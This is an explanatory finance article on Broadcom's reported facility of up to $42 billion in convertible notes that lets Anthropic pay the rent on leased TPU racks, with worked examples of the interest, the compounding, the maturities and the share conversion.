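# Broadcom's $42 billion loan to Anthropic for AI chips

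## The companies, the chips and how the deal became public

Broadcom, an American supplier of semiconductors and infrastructure software, has agreed to lend up to $42 billion to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. The loan is only for helping Anthropic lease tensor processing units, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to the five-year lease, and the loan could cover about a third of that. The agreement took effect on March 31, 2026. Anthropic's part in it became public six months later, when Reuters reported on Anthropic's prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). KSL also ran the Reuters story, under the title *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

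Under the agreement, an Anthropic subsidiary leases the chips and owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Anthropic buys no chips and Broadcom hands over no money, although some headlines suggest a loan to buy chips. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reported that "the money would come through convertible notes", but the contract, which Anthropic has since published, provides for no such payment. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the contract lets Anthropic give Broadcom a note (a written promise to pay later) in place of rent, and that no amount drawn on a note may ever reach Anthropic as cash. The notes carry interest and are called convertible because they can be turned into Anthropic shares on agreed terms.

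### Who does what

Google owns the design of the tensor processing unit, or TPU, and the software that runs on it. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom turns Google's architecture into a physical layout for the silicon and adds the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, the power management, and the packaging that joins the finished silicon to the rest of the machine. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, then makes the chip.

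In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement with Google to develop and supply future generations of its TPUs, and a second agreement to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks through as late as 2031, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom's TPU business therefore does not depend on Anthropic alone.

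Anthropic is the last company in the chain. It uses the chips to train its models and then to run those models to answer customers' requests. TPUs are one of three kinds of hardware it uses for this. Anthropic (2026) said the other two are Amazon's Trainium AI chips and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and that Amazon remained its main cloud provider.

Anthropic can rent computing time on TPUs from Google Cloud or get the hardware through Broadcom. Verdict's *Broadcom expands chip deals with Google and Anthropic* lists both routes for the capacity that Anthropic expects from 2027. The equipment lease and the $42 billion of notes are part of the Broadcom route, and Anthropic pays Google separately for cloud services.

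Banks and investment firms provide the money to buy the hardware before Anthropic has paid its rent on it. In the most recent example, on October 26, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion for a new special-purpose vehicle, a company whose only business is to own certain assets and owe the debt that paid for them. The vehicle buys accelerators and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, which never owns them. The lenders have a claim on the rent and the equipment, and Broadcom backs part of the debt.

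Anthropic is one of several Broadcom customers, though a fast-growing one. AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*, a summary of the company's results for the quarter to August 2026, lists six AI developers for which Broadcom works on custom chips: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two unnamed companies. Anthropic should be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and 2028.

### TPUs, XPUs, racks and gigawatts

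A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is an AI accelerator, a chip that does a narrow range of arithmetic very fast. Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers, called tensors. An ordinary processor can do the same calculations, but far more slowly and with more electricity for each one. Anthropic's TPUs for 2026 are from Google's seventh generation, called Ironwood, and an eighth generation follows in 2027.

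XPU is Broadcom's term for any AI accelerator it designs for one particular customer. Google's TPU is an XPU, and so is MTIA, the chip that Broadcom develops with Meta. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, called MTIA an XPU on the June call with analysts, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. An Nvidia GPU is not an XPU, because Nvidia sells the same product to everyone. The documents on this deal use both "TPU" and "XPU", which causes some confusion. Anthropic wrote in April of "TPU capacity", while the October announcement of the $63 billion refers to "Broadcom XPU AI accelerators" for Anthropic.

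Training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the connections matter almost as much as the chips. A rack is a cabinet of connected chips, with its power supply and cooling. The distances within a rack are short enough for copper cable, which Tan described on the same call as one of Broadcom's strengths. Racks are also the unit of the deal, in which investors buy them and Anthropic leases them. If the rent stopped, somebody would have to lease the racks again or sell them.

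For anything larger than a rack, the industry measures computing capacity in electrical power. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and "a gigawatt of TPUs" means as many chips as a site with that much power can run. This measure makes sense where electricity is harder to get than floor space. But it is imprecise because newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a gigawatt of 2027 hardware should do more work than a gigawatt of 2026 hardware. It also doesn't indicate the price. Tan said in March that Broadcom was off to a good start in supplying Anthropic with one gigawatt during 2026, and the April agreement added several more gigawatts from 2027.

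### Broadcom's fiscal year

Many of the forecasts in this story use Broadcom's fiscal year, which ends around the start of November. The second quarter of fiscal 2026 ended on May 3, according to the cover of Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the third ended on August 2, as Broadcom (2026) stated with its September results. A fourth quarter of thirteen weeks would end on November 1, so fiscal 2027 has already begun, and it includes about two months of calendar 2026.

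The difference between fiscal and calendar years matters when comparing forecasts. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. The lenders behind the $63 billion expect deliveries to start in calendar 2027. Racks that Broadcom ships in December 2027 would fall in calendar 2027 for the lenders but in fiscal 2028 in Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom has not yet reported results for the last quarter of fiscal 2026, for which it has forecast total revenue of about $34.8 billion. FN2's *Broadcom Inc. earnings overview* lists those results for December 9.

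### How the deal came out

Anthropic announced its expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom on April 6, six days after the date of the note agreement. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it the company's most significant computing commitment to date. The announcement covered power, location and customer demand but did not mention a loan. Broadcom's filing that month said that Anthropic's use of the new capacity would depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success, and that the companies were in talks with operational and financial partners about the deployment. This hinted that someone would lend money, but did not indicate who or how much.

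In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that Broadcom was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone over more than $60 billion of debt to finance chips for Anthropic and others. The notes did not become public until the autumn.

The main events, all in 2026, run as follows.

- March 31: The note purchase agreement between Anthropic and Broadcom took effect.
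- April 6: Anthropic announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom for multiple gigawatts of TPU capacity.
- June: Broadcom launched a financing platform with Apollo and Blackstone, through which outside investors pay for racks and lease them to AI companies.
- September: Broadcom described the note facility in its quarterly filing without naming the customer.
- October 1: Reuters named the customer, from Anthropic's unpublished prospectus.
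- October 7: Journalists reported that Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion to finance chips for OpenAI.
- October 26: Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly, on the day that the banks and Blackstone announced the $63 billion.
- November: Anthropic completed its IPO.

Between October 1 and October 26, nearly everything the public knew about the notes came from Reuters's reading of a prospectus that others could not check. Dina noted that The Next Web had not seen it. Broadcom did not comment to Reuters, and Anthropic declined to. The contracts were then published with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Rijo counted 33 exhibits, including the note agreement and the chip lease, and the $42 billion in the contract matched the figure Reuters had reported.

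Anthropic redacted many terms from the exhibits. American securities rules allow this for terms that a company treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. Rijo found that the redactions included the price per pod (a large group of linked chips) and several of the prices at which financing converts into shares. Outsiders can now follow how the notes work, but they cannot work out from the lease what a given quantity of hardware costs.

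A day after the $63 billion announcement, Broadcom filed a further notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. According to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026), Broadcom filed it under the heading for new financial obligations, including those from off-balance-sheet arrangements. The deal therefore brought Broadcom a financial obligation as well as a large order.

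Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it did not expect to sell any notes before its IPO closed. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), of November 17, put the likely price at $70 to $78 a share. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The wait Anthropic described is over, and it now has far more cash to pay rent if it prefers not to borrow.

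### Six sums that are easy to confuse

Two of the figures in reports on these deals come from an earlier transaction. Apollo and Blackstone had agreed to finance $35 billion of computing capacity for Anthropic, and Broadcom had provided a backstop of up to $29 billion, a promise to cover part of the investors' loss if the rent stopped, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

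| Sum | Who owes what to whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $125.2 billion | Anthropic owes five years' rent on TPUs under its lease | Signed |
| $42 billion | Anthropic may give Broadcom notes for up to this much, in place of rent | Signed |
| $35 billion | Apollo and Blackstone owe this much in funding for hardware that Anthropic uses | Signed |
| $29 billion | Broadcom would owe those investors up to this much if Anthropic stopped paying | Signed |
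| $60 billion | Lenders would advance more than this for chips for Anthropic and others | Under negotiation in August; a $63 billion deal followed in October |
| $50 billion | Investors would advance more than this for OpenAI's chips | Reported in October as under negotiation |

The amounts in the column overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. The $42 billion finances part of the $125.2 billion, and the $29 billion is a promise about the $35 billion. The $60 billion reported in August and the $63 billion reported in October are similar in size and purpose and seem to be the same project at two stages, although Apollo took part in the August talks and is not named among the lead partners in October.

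Some of these figures are easy to confuse with others. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated last spring that Broadcom would record $42 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027, but that is a sales forecast unrelated to the notes. The senior part of the $63 billion deal, the debt that lenders can claim first, comes to about $43.5 billion, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic also committed in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, which is unrelated to the money that Broadcom is seeking for OpenAI.

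## The five-year chip lease and Anthropic's gigawatt plan

The notes and the outside financing both depend on Anthropic's promise to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years (Reuters, citing the prospectus, in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). That is about 14% of Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure commitments, which were $895.4 billion in early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

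### Leasing, buying and cloud service

Anthropic has arranged to use TPUs in three ways, by paying a cloud provider for computing time, buying chips, and leasing them. In October 2025 it announced that it would expand its use of Google Cloud, with access to up to one million TPUs. In December Hock Tan named Anthropic as the customer that had ordered $10 billion worth of TPUs through Broadcom, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The equipment lease followed in 2026.

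| | Buying | Equipment lease | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the racks | Anthropic | Broadcom, or a vehicle that outside investors fund | The cloud provider |
| Who bears the fall in their value | Anthropic | The owner, for whatever the rent has not repaid | The cloud provider |
| Who supplies the building and power | Anthropic | Anthropic, which rents both from others | The cloud provider |

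The second row matters most for AI chips because they lose value quickly. Under a lease, Anthropic pays for its 2026 racks until the term ends, even if the newer ones due in 2027 do the same work more cheaply. When the term ends, the owner can lease the five-year-old racks again or sell them. The owner's risk depends on the rent. If five years of rent repay the full cost of the hardware with interest, the owner can afford to get almost nothing for the used racks, and Anthropic has in effect paid for the fall in value. If the rent repays only part of the cost, the owner needs a good resale price.

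Broadcom may take some of that risk back from the investors who own racks. Amie Thuener, its chief financial officer, said on the September call with analysts that Broadcom might provide "modest residual value guarantees" where necessary (Statementdog's transcript, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). These are promises about what used equipment will be worth.

A chip lease and a long cloud contract can both commit the customer to years of payments whether or not it uses the computing, but they differ more clearly in who provides the building. A cloud provider sells computing that is already running, while a rack of leased TPUs needs a building with enough power and cooling, which Anthropic rents separately. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, found that some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long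 as its chip leases. When a chip lease ends, Anthropic can put newer chips in the same building, but it may have another 15 years of power to pay for, so it will need some chips there.

Anthropic owns very little of this. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while at the end of June it had about $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun.

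### What Anthropic owes each quarter

Anthropic leases the chips through a subsidiary. Companies often do this because a subsidiary's creditors can normally claim only the subsidiary's assets, unless the parent has guaranteed the debt. Reuters did not mention a guarantee. Even without one, the notes weaken this protection because Anthropic itself is Broadcom's counterparty in the note agreement. Whenever Anthropic gives Broadcom a note instead of rent, it takes on the subsidiary's debt.

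Spread evenly over five years, the $125.2 billion in rent would be $6.26 billion a quarter, or about $25 billion a year.

The actual payments are unlikely to be that even. Under American accounting rules, a lease starts when the owner makes the equipment available to the tenant, which can be long after the two sides sign. Broadcom will deliver TPUs to Anthropic over several years. If each batch of racks has its own five-year term, the rent will start low, rise as racks arrive, and fall as the earliest terms run out.

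Staggered deliveries could lower Anthropic's early payments without changing the $125.2 billion total. Suppose the racks came in four equal batches, one each quarter, and each batch carried five years of level rent from its delivery. Anthropic would owe about $1.57 billion in the first quarter and $3.13 billion in the second, and would reach $6.26 billion only in the fourth. It would pay $15.7 billion in the first year instead of $25 billion, and would make its last payment in the 23rd quarter, five and a half years after the first.

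Reuters reported the total and the length of the lease, but not when rent starts or whether all the racks share one term. The $6.26 billion is therefore an average, and a poor guide to what Anthropic will pay in any particular quarter of 2027.

Anthropic redacted the price per pod, so outsiders can't divide the total rent by it to estimate how many pods Anthropic is leasing, and from that the number of chips and the power they need. Anthropic also withheld the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's funding and the revenue targets that trigger Google's, Rijo reported, so its other chip deals offer little help with the estimate.

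### The deposit and the default terms

In April 2026, soon after the note agreement took effect, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, according to the Reuters story on KSL. Anthropic still owned the cash but could not spend it freely. Reuters connected the deposit to the convertible notes. Anthropic did not expect to sell any notes before its IPO in November, so Broadcom had this security months before there was any note debt.

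Anthropic may have to add to the account "in certain circumstances", according to Reuters, which does not give the size of the deposit or say what would require Anthropic to add more. Lenders often ask for more security when a borrower's finances weaken, and such a term would take cash from Anthropic when it was already short. A top-up tied to the amount of leased hardware would be much less dangerous, because Anthropic could plan for it.

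The prospectus also warns that certain failures to pay, or to perform other duties under the contracts, could make a substantial portion of the lease obligations due immediately. This is called acceleration. It lets the owner claim much of the future rent at once instead of waiting for each payment to fall due, which gives the owner a far larger claim if the tenant goes bankrupt.

Assuming level rent, Anthropic would have paid about $25 billion after one year and have about $100 billion left to pay. Missing one $6.26 billion payment could then make a large part of that $100 billion due early. Reuters did not report what share would fall due, or how long Anthropic would have to correct a default before the clause applied.

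The same defaults would limit Anthropic's ability to cover the accelerated rent with the $42 billion facility. Anthropic can therefore use the notes when it would rather keep its cash, but it can't count on them after a serious default, when the owner may also want the hardware back. Under the first outside financing, a default by Anthropic would let Broadcom either take over the lease or have the racks sold, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

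### From one gigawatt to sixteen

Tan set out Anthropic's plan on the September 2 call. Broadcom is deploying 1 gigawatt of Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. It expects Anthropic to deploy another 5 gigawatts in 2027, using 8i, a version of the next generation. Tan said Broadcom had "clear line of sight to deliver an incremental 10 gigawatts" in 2028. When an analyst asked whether the 10 gigawatts included Google's chips, Tan said they were just for Anthropic, according to Statementdog.

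These are yearly additions, so the plan totals 16 gigawatts by the end of 2028. OpenAI's part of Broadcom's plan is 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and more than 5 in 2028. Together the two companies would have over 22 gigawatts, which fits Thuener's statement that the financing platform should enable more than 20 gigawatts for them by the end of 2028.

The plan grew quickly during the year. In March, Tan expected 1 gigawatt in 2026 and more than 3 in 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Broadcom's April filing listed about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, CRN reported. Heise's *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs* cites a Financial Times report that a person close to Anthropic then expected the company's total capacity, from all suppliers, to reach 5 gigawatts in the coming years. Five months later, Broadcom alone was planning for more than three times that total.

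| Broadcom's statement in 2026 | For 2026 | From or in 2027 | For 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March call | 1 GW | More than 3 GW, expected | No figure |
| April filing | No figure | About 3.5 GW, with conditions | No figure |
| June call | Over 1 GW | 5 GW, under an April agreement | No figure |
| September call | 1 GW, in deployment | 5 GW, expected | 10 GW, "line of sight" |

The gigawatt for 2026 is the most certain part of the plan. Broadcom was already shipping the chips in September, and Thuener said that the $35 billion from outside investors was for a 1-gigawatt deployment already under way. It is not entirely clear which contract covers that gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* counted 1 gigawatt for 2026 under the Google Cloud agreement of October 2025. Anthropic had said that the Google Cloud expansion would bring "well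 over a gigawatt" online in 2026. Some of Anthropic's new TPU capacity may therefore be cloud service and some leased hardware, and adding the two announcements together could count the same chips twice.

The agreement for 2027 is signed, but its size is less certain. Broadcom's April filing said Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts through Broadcom, as part of a larger commitment by Anthropic. In June, Tan said the April agreement would give Anthropic access to another 5 gigawatts, according to AllMind AI's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*. Anthropic may be getting the extra 1.5 gigawatts other than through Broadcom, or the companies may have enlarged the deal. Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts", which fits both figures.

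The agreement is also conditional on Anthropic's continued commercial success. In June, Tan said Broadcom had a "contractual commitment" to deploy OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, but he described the Anthropic deal as an agreement to enable access. Such conditions are common in Anthropic's contracts. About $213.8 billion of its total commitments is in arrangements that it may have a right to end or that depend on conditions before they start, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026).

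The 10 gigawatts for 2028 are a forecast. "Line of sight" is a sales term for business a supplier expects, and Tan mentioned no signed order for that year. The financing had not been arranged either. When an analyst asked whether Broadcom's financing platform would pay for most of the 2028 capacity, Thuener said that Broadcom would decide case by case and that its customers would seek money from many sources.

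### How many gigawatts the rent pays for

Public figures do not show how much capacity Anthropic gets for its $125.2 billion. Reuters did not report the lease's size in gigawatts, and Broadcom did not say on the September call how the sum relates to its delivery schedule.

The lease probably covers more than 1 gigawatt. Outside investors provided $35 billion for a 1-gigawatt deployment, and the $125.2 billion in rent is more than three and a half times that. Rent has to repay the hardware and give the owner a return, but a return that large over five years would be extraordinary. The lease almost certainly doesn't cover all 16 gigawatts, though. Tan said in September that Broadcom's own products cost $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, so the hardware for 16 gigawatts would cost at least $320 billion.

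The timing suggests a connection with the April agreement, since the note agreement took effect only six days before Anthropic announced the new capacity. Even if they are connected, it is unclear whether the lease covers 3.5 gigawatts or 5, and whether it includes the racks that arrive in 2026. Any price per gigawatt for this lease is therefore a guess, and one calculated from 3.5 gigawatts would be over 40% higher than one calculated from 5.

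Heise put the cost of a gigawatt at around $35 billion to $50 billion, mainly for hardware. This covers buying and installing the equipment, but rent would also include the owner's interest and profit.

### Sites, power and possible delays

Broadcom makes the hardware but expects its customers to find the sites. Customers need what the industry calls "land, power and shell", where the shell is the data centre building without its computers. Tan said Broadcom checks how much of each a customer has before it believes a deployment will happen, because construction takes so long. He named no sites for Anthropic's 15 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028.

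Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked how Broadcom could be certain of business from Anthropic and OpenAI when they often get land and power from cloud providers, which may prefer other chips. Tan conceded that both companies use third-party services for now, but he expects them to run their own data centres and said this was already happening. That answers the question better for later years than for 2027, when Anthropic is supposed to deploy five times as much Broadcom hardware as in 2026.

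Other shortages could delay the chips. Broadcom needs advanced silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory, and substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of the machine. It plans to start making substrates at its own factory in Singapore in fiscal 2027. The servers also need ordinary system memory, which customers have to secure for themselves. Tan said any of these might become the bottleneck at different times, and that the availability of sites determines when capacity can start operating.

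Broadcom's revenue forecast already allows for delay. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the plans of Broadcom's customers and got about 30 gigawatts for 2027 and 2028. Broadcom forecasts about $345 billion of AI revenue for those two fiscal years, or $11.5 billion per gigawatt. But Tan's range was $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $345 billion would pay for only about 12 to 17 gigawatts, roughly half of what the customers plan.

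Tan explained that Broadcom had conservatively assumed "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts. Half is much less than that phrase suggests, but the comparison is rough because Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt may vary widely, as it sells chips to some customers and whole racks to others, and its fiscal years do not match the plans' calendar years. Still, Broadcom can meet its forecast even if Anthropic deploys much less than 15 gigawatts by the end of 2028.

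According to Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan was confident that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors in the two years, and added that this did not require customers to have deployed all 30 gigawatts by then. The Statementdog transcript has Tan saying that Broadcom "won't ship" that amount, which must be an error, since he had just forecast almost exactly that figure.

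If rent starts when the racks arrive and the building is late, Anthropic would be paying for machines it cannot switch on. A quarter's delay to all the leased hardware would waste about $6.26 billion in rent at the level rate. If rent starts only when the racks are running, the owner would bear the delay and would have to pay interest on its hardware debt before receiving any rent.

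## The $42 billion note facility: debt that pays the rent

Under its Note Purchase Agreement with Broadcom, Anthropic can cover its TPU rent with notes until they reach $42 billion. At a constant rent of $6.26 billion a quarter, the notes would cover about 6.7 quarters.

The notes would last longer if Anthropic used them while the racks were still arriving. If the racks came in four equal quarterly batches, $42 billion of notes could cover all the rent on the chips for a little over two years before Anthropic had to pay any in cash.

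The agreement is Exhibit 4.4 to Anthropic's registration statement. According to Rijo, it is the largest of the financing documents in the filing, which include five agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. The published copy is the execution version, the final text for signature.

### What the notes can pay for

Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the fees it owes Broadcom under the equipment lease, not to pay for electricity, salaries or its Google Cloud bill.

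This protects Broadcom in a way a cash loan would not. A borrower with $42 billion in cash could spend it on Nvidia's chips. With the notes, Anthropic can borrow only against rent it already owes Broadcom, so if Broadcom delivers fewer racks and charges less rent, Anthropic can borrow less.

The restriction has less effect on how Anthropic spends its money overall. If Anthropic covers a $6.26 billion bill with a note, it keeps that much cash to spend on anything, including a competitor's chips.

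The notes may not cover all of Anthropic's TPU rent, because Broadcom will not own all the racks. In the $63 billion deal that Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced, a special-purpose vehicle will own the racks, and it needs cash to repay its own lenders. If Anthropic owes rent directly to the vehicle, the notes would not cover that rent, because it is not a fee owed to Broadcom. If Broadcom collects the rent and passes it on, Broadcom would have to find the cash itself whenever Anthropic paid with a note.

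### One quarter's rent, from invoice to repayment

Here is how a note would work for one quarter at the level rent, at the normal interest rate of 9% a year.

1. Anthropic's subsidiary owes Broadcom $6.26 billion for the quarter.
2. Anthropic issues a note for $6.26 billion. Broadcom treats the rent as paid, and no cash moves in either direction.
3. Three months later, Broadcom is due a quarter of a year's interest, which is 2.25%, or $141 million. Anthropic does not pay it. The interest goes onto the debt, which becomes $6.40 billion.
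4. The next quarter's interest is 2.25% of the larger sum, or $144 million. After a year, Anthropic owes $6.84 billion.
5. Eventually Anthropic repays the debt in cash, or the debt converts into Anthropic shares. If that happened after five years, the amount would be $9.77 billion.

The second step turns the subsidiary's current rent bill into Anthropic's own debt. Three months later, the subsidiary owes another $6.26 billion, and Anthropic must again choose between paying cash and issuing a second note.

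### The 9% and 13% rates

Anthropic pays 9% a year on notes it issues in normal conditions and 13% on notes it issues during what the agreement calls a Breach Period, Rijo reported. On Rijo's description, a note issued at 9% would stay at 9% if a Breach Period began later. With many loans, a default raises the rate on everything the borrower already owes.

At the higher rate of 13%, a $6.26 billion note would grow to $11.87 billion in five years, $2.1 billion more than at 9%.

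Anthropic must be able to issue at least some notes during a Breach Period, because a 13% rate would be pointless if a breach closed the facility altogether. Certain defaults could also limit its use of the facility, according to the Reuters story on KSL. Most likely, then, lesser breaches make new notes more expensive, while more serious ones restrict or stop them.

Broadcom does not appear to be lending to Anthropic cheaply, since its 9% rate is close to what other investors charge for taking Anthropic's credit risk. The first outside financing of Anthropic's chips included $4.5 billion of debt without any support from Broadcom, and the news site Forkast reported that this debt trades at roughly 8.5%. The comparison is inexact because Broadcom's notes differ in two ways. They can convert into shares, for which lenders usually accept lower interest, but Broadcom has to wait for its interest,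 for which lenders usually charge more.

### How the debt compounds

Interest that a borrower adds to its debt instead of paying in cash is called payment in kind. It helps a borrower that is short of cash now and expects to have more later, but the borrower then pays interest on its interest. With quarterly compounding, an annual rate of 9% becomes 9.31% over a year, and 13% becomes 13.65%.

The table shows what Anthropic would owe if it issued all $42 billion of notes on one day and repaid nothing. It covers five years to match the length of the chip lease, but the notes may run for a different period.

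| Years after issue | Debt at 9% | Debt at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $42.0 billion | $42.0 billion |
| 1 | $45.9 billion | $47.7 billion |
| 2 | $50.2 billion | $54.2 billion |
| 3 | $54.9 billion | $61.6 billion |
| 4 | $60.0 billion | $70.1 billion |
| 5 | $65.5 billion | $79.6 billion |

At 9%, interest over five years totals $23.5 billion, of which $18.9 billion is simple interest and $4.6 billion comes from compounding. At 13%, compounding adds $10.3 billion.

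Both columns overstate what Anthropic is likely to owe. It can't issue $42 billion of notes in one day unless it owes that much rent that day, and it would pay 13% on all of them only if it issued every one during a Breach Period. In a more realistic case, Anthropic would issue six quarterly notes of $6.26 billion and a seventh for the remaining $4.44 billion, all at 9%. Five years after the first note, it would owe about $61.5 billion, including $19.5 billion of interest. That interest would add about 16% to the $125.2 billion cost of the lease.

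If the added interest counts towards the $42 billion limit, interest on the early notes would use up part of it, and the facility would cover about 6.2 quarters of level rent instead of 6.7.

Payment in kind makes Broadcom wait for its money and also deprives it of an early warning. When a borrower owes cash interest every quarter, a missed payment alerts the lender that something is wrong. These notes require no quarterly payment, so Broadcom would have to look for other signs of trouble, such as problems in Anthropic's accounts or late payment of any rent still owed in cash.

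### When the notes fall due, and who gets paid first

The maturity of a note is the date by which the borrower has to repay it. Anthropic pays no interest before then, so the whole debt and all its interest could fall due at once.

Suppose the rent is the same every quarter, Anthropic covers the first seven quarters with notes as far as the limit allows, and each note runs for five years. The first note would fall due just after the last rent payment. Anthropic would pay almost no cash for the first seven quarters, then rent for the next thirteen, then about $9.8 billion a quarter for six quarters as the notes matured, and finally a smaller payment. The notes would in effect stretch a five-year lease over nearly seven years.

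Three-year notes would be much harder to manage. The first would fall due with two years left on the lease. That quarter, Anthropic would owe $8.2 billion on the note that had postponed its earlier rent, plus $6.26 billion in current rent. The total, about $14.4 billion, is more than twice the quarterly rent.

If Anthropic could not pay its debts, Broadcom's losses would depend on how the notes rank against Anthropic's other debts. Creditors with a claim on particular assets are paid first from the value of those assets. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains, followed by subordinated creditors once the unsecured creditors have been paid in full, and then shareholders. Anthropic's other lenders include those under a separate credit agreement that it published with the same filing.

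Reuters did not report the notes' maturity or ranking. Anthropic's restricted cash deposit probably gives Broadcom some protection regardless of how the rest of its claim ranks, because that money would normally go to Broadcom before other creditors. A small deposit would cover little of a debt of $42 billion or more.

A claim on Anthropic itself also has a weakness, because if a subsidiary fails, its own creditors are paid from its assets before the parent's creditors get anything. Broadcom would therefore do less well from the notes if Anthropic held its valuable assets in subsidiaries with large debts than if it held them directly.

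### Conversion into shares

If a note converts, the holder gets more shares when the conversion price is lower. The two sides have agreed on either that price or how to calculate it.

After five years, the single $6.26 billion note would have grown to $9.77 billion. At a hypothetical conversion price of $60 a share, it would convert into about 163 million Anthropic shares. If the shares then traded at $83, they would be worth $13.5 billion, and Broadcom would be much better off converting. If they traded at $40, they would be worth $6.5 billion, and Broadcom would be better off with the $9.77 billion in cash.

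So it matters who decides whether the notes convert. If Broadcom does, it can take the shares when they are worth more than the debt and demand cash when they are worth less. If Anthropic can force a conversion, it can get rid of a debt it cannot afford to repay, leaving Broadcom with shares in a struggling company. Some convertible notes instead convert automatically on an event such as an IPO. Reuters did not report which arrangement applies to Broadcom's notes.

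If Broadcom's conversion price is among those Anthropic redacted, other shareholders know how large the debt may become but can't work out how many new shares it could convert into.

If the notes converted at the IPO price of $83 a share, $42 billion of them would become about 506 million shares, and the $65.5 billion that Anthropic would owe after five years would become about 790 million. Anthropic's IPO was for 1,127 million shares. Reuters reported before the IPO that it could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. At that value, the larger holding would be a little over 3% of the company. A much lower conversion price would make the holding larger.

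Any shares Broadcom got for its notes might well be Anthropic's Class N stock, since Broadcom already owns some. Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires one. Their holders are mainly strategic business partners, and the shares generally become ordinary voting Class A shares once the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's final amendment before the IPO.

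Convertible debt can also make a rise in the borrower's share price appear as a loss in its accounts. Anthropic had issued other convertible notes before the IPO. As its share value rose, the shares it would owe on those notes became more valuable, so it had to revalue the notes upwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, traced an $80 billion "loss" to this revaluation and considered the notes effectively converted already. None of that loss came from the Broadcom facility, because Anthropic had not issued any notes under it. If it does issue them and accounts for them in the same way, a rise in its share price could again produce a reported loss.

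### What the IPO changes

Before November, Anthropic's shares had no public price. Occasional funding rounds set the company's valuation, including a $65 billion round that valued it at $965 billion two months after the note agreement took effect. If Broadcom had converted a note at that time, it would have received shares that were hard to value and sell.

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 19, which makes Broadcom's right to convert more useful than it was in March. Broadcom can now compare the market price with the conversion price on any day, and it could sell the shares on the market after converting, subject to any limits on when it may sell. Whether the right is also worth more depends on how the conversion price is set. If the two sides fixed it in March, Broadcom would benefit from the rise in Anthropic's value since then, but it would gain much less if the price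 follows the market.

The IPO also raised far more cash than the notes could replace. Anthropic (2026) put its share of the proceeds at about $91.6 billion before fees. The offering totaled $93.5 billion, more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks that ran the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Seven technology companies, including Broadcom, bought a further $26 billion of Class N shares at the IPO price. Anthropic therefore received about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly three times the limit on the notes and 94% of five years' rent.

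### Broadcom's right to name a financing partner

Broadcom may not end up holding the notes itself. Under the agreement it can designate a financing partner, Reuters reported.

The likely purpose is to let Broadcom collect its rent in cash even when Anthropic does not pay in cash. A partner would pay Broadcom $6.26 billion for a quarter's rent, and Anthropic would owe the partner that amount plus interest.

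If Broadcom held all $42 billion of notes, it would go without almost seven quarters of rent after already paying to have the chips and racks made. If a partner took the notes, Broadcom would have the money straight away but would give up the interest and the right to convert, unless it kept a share of the notes.

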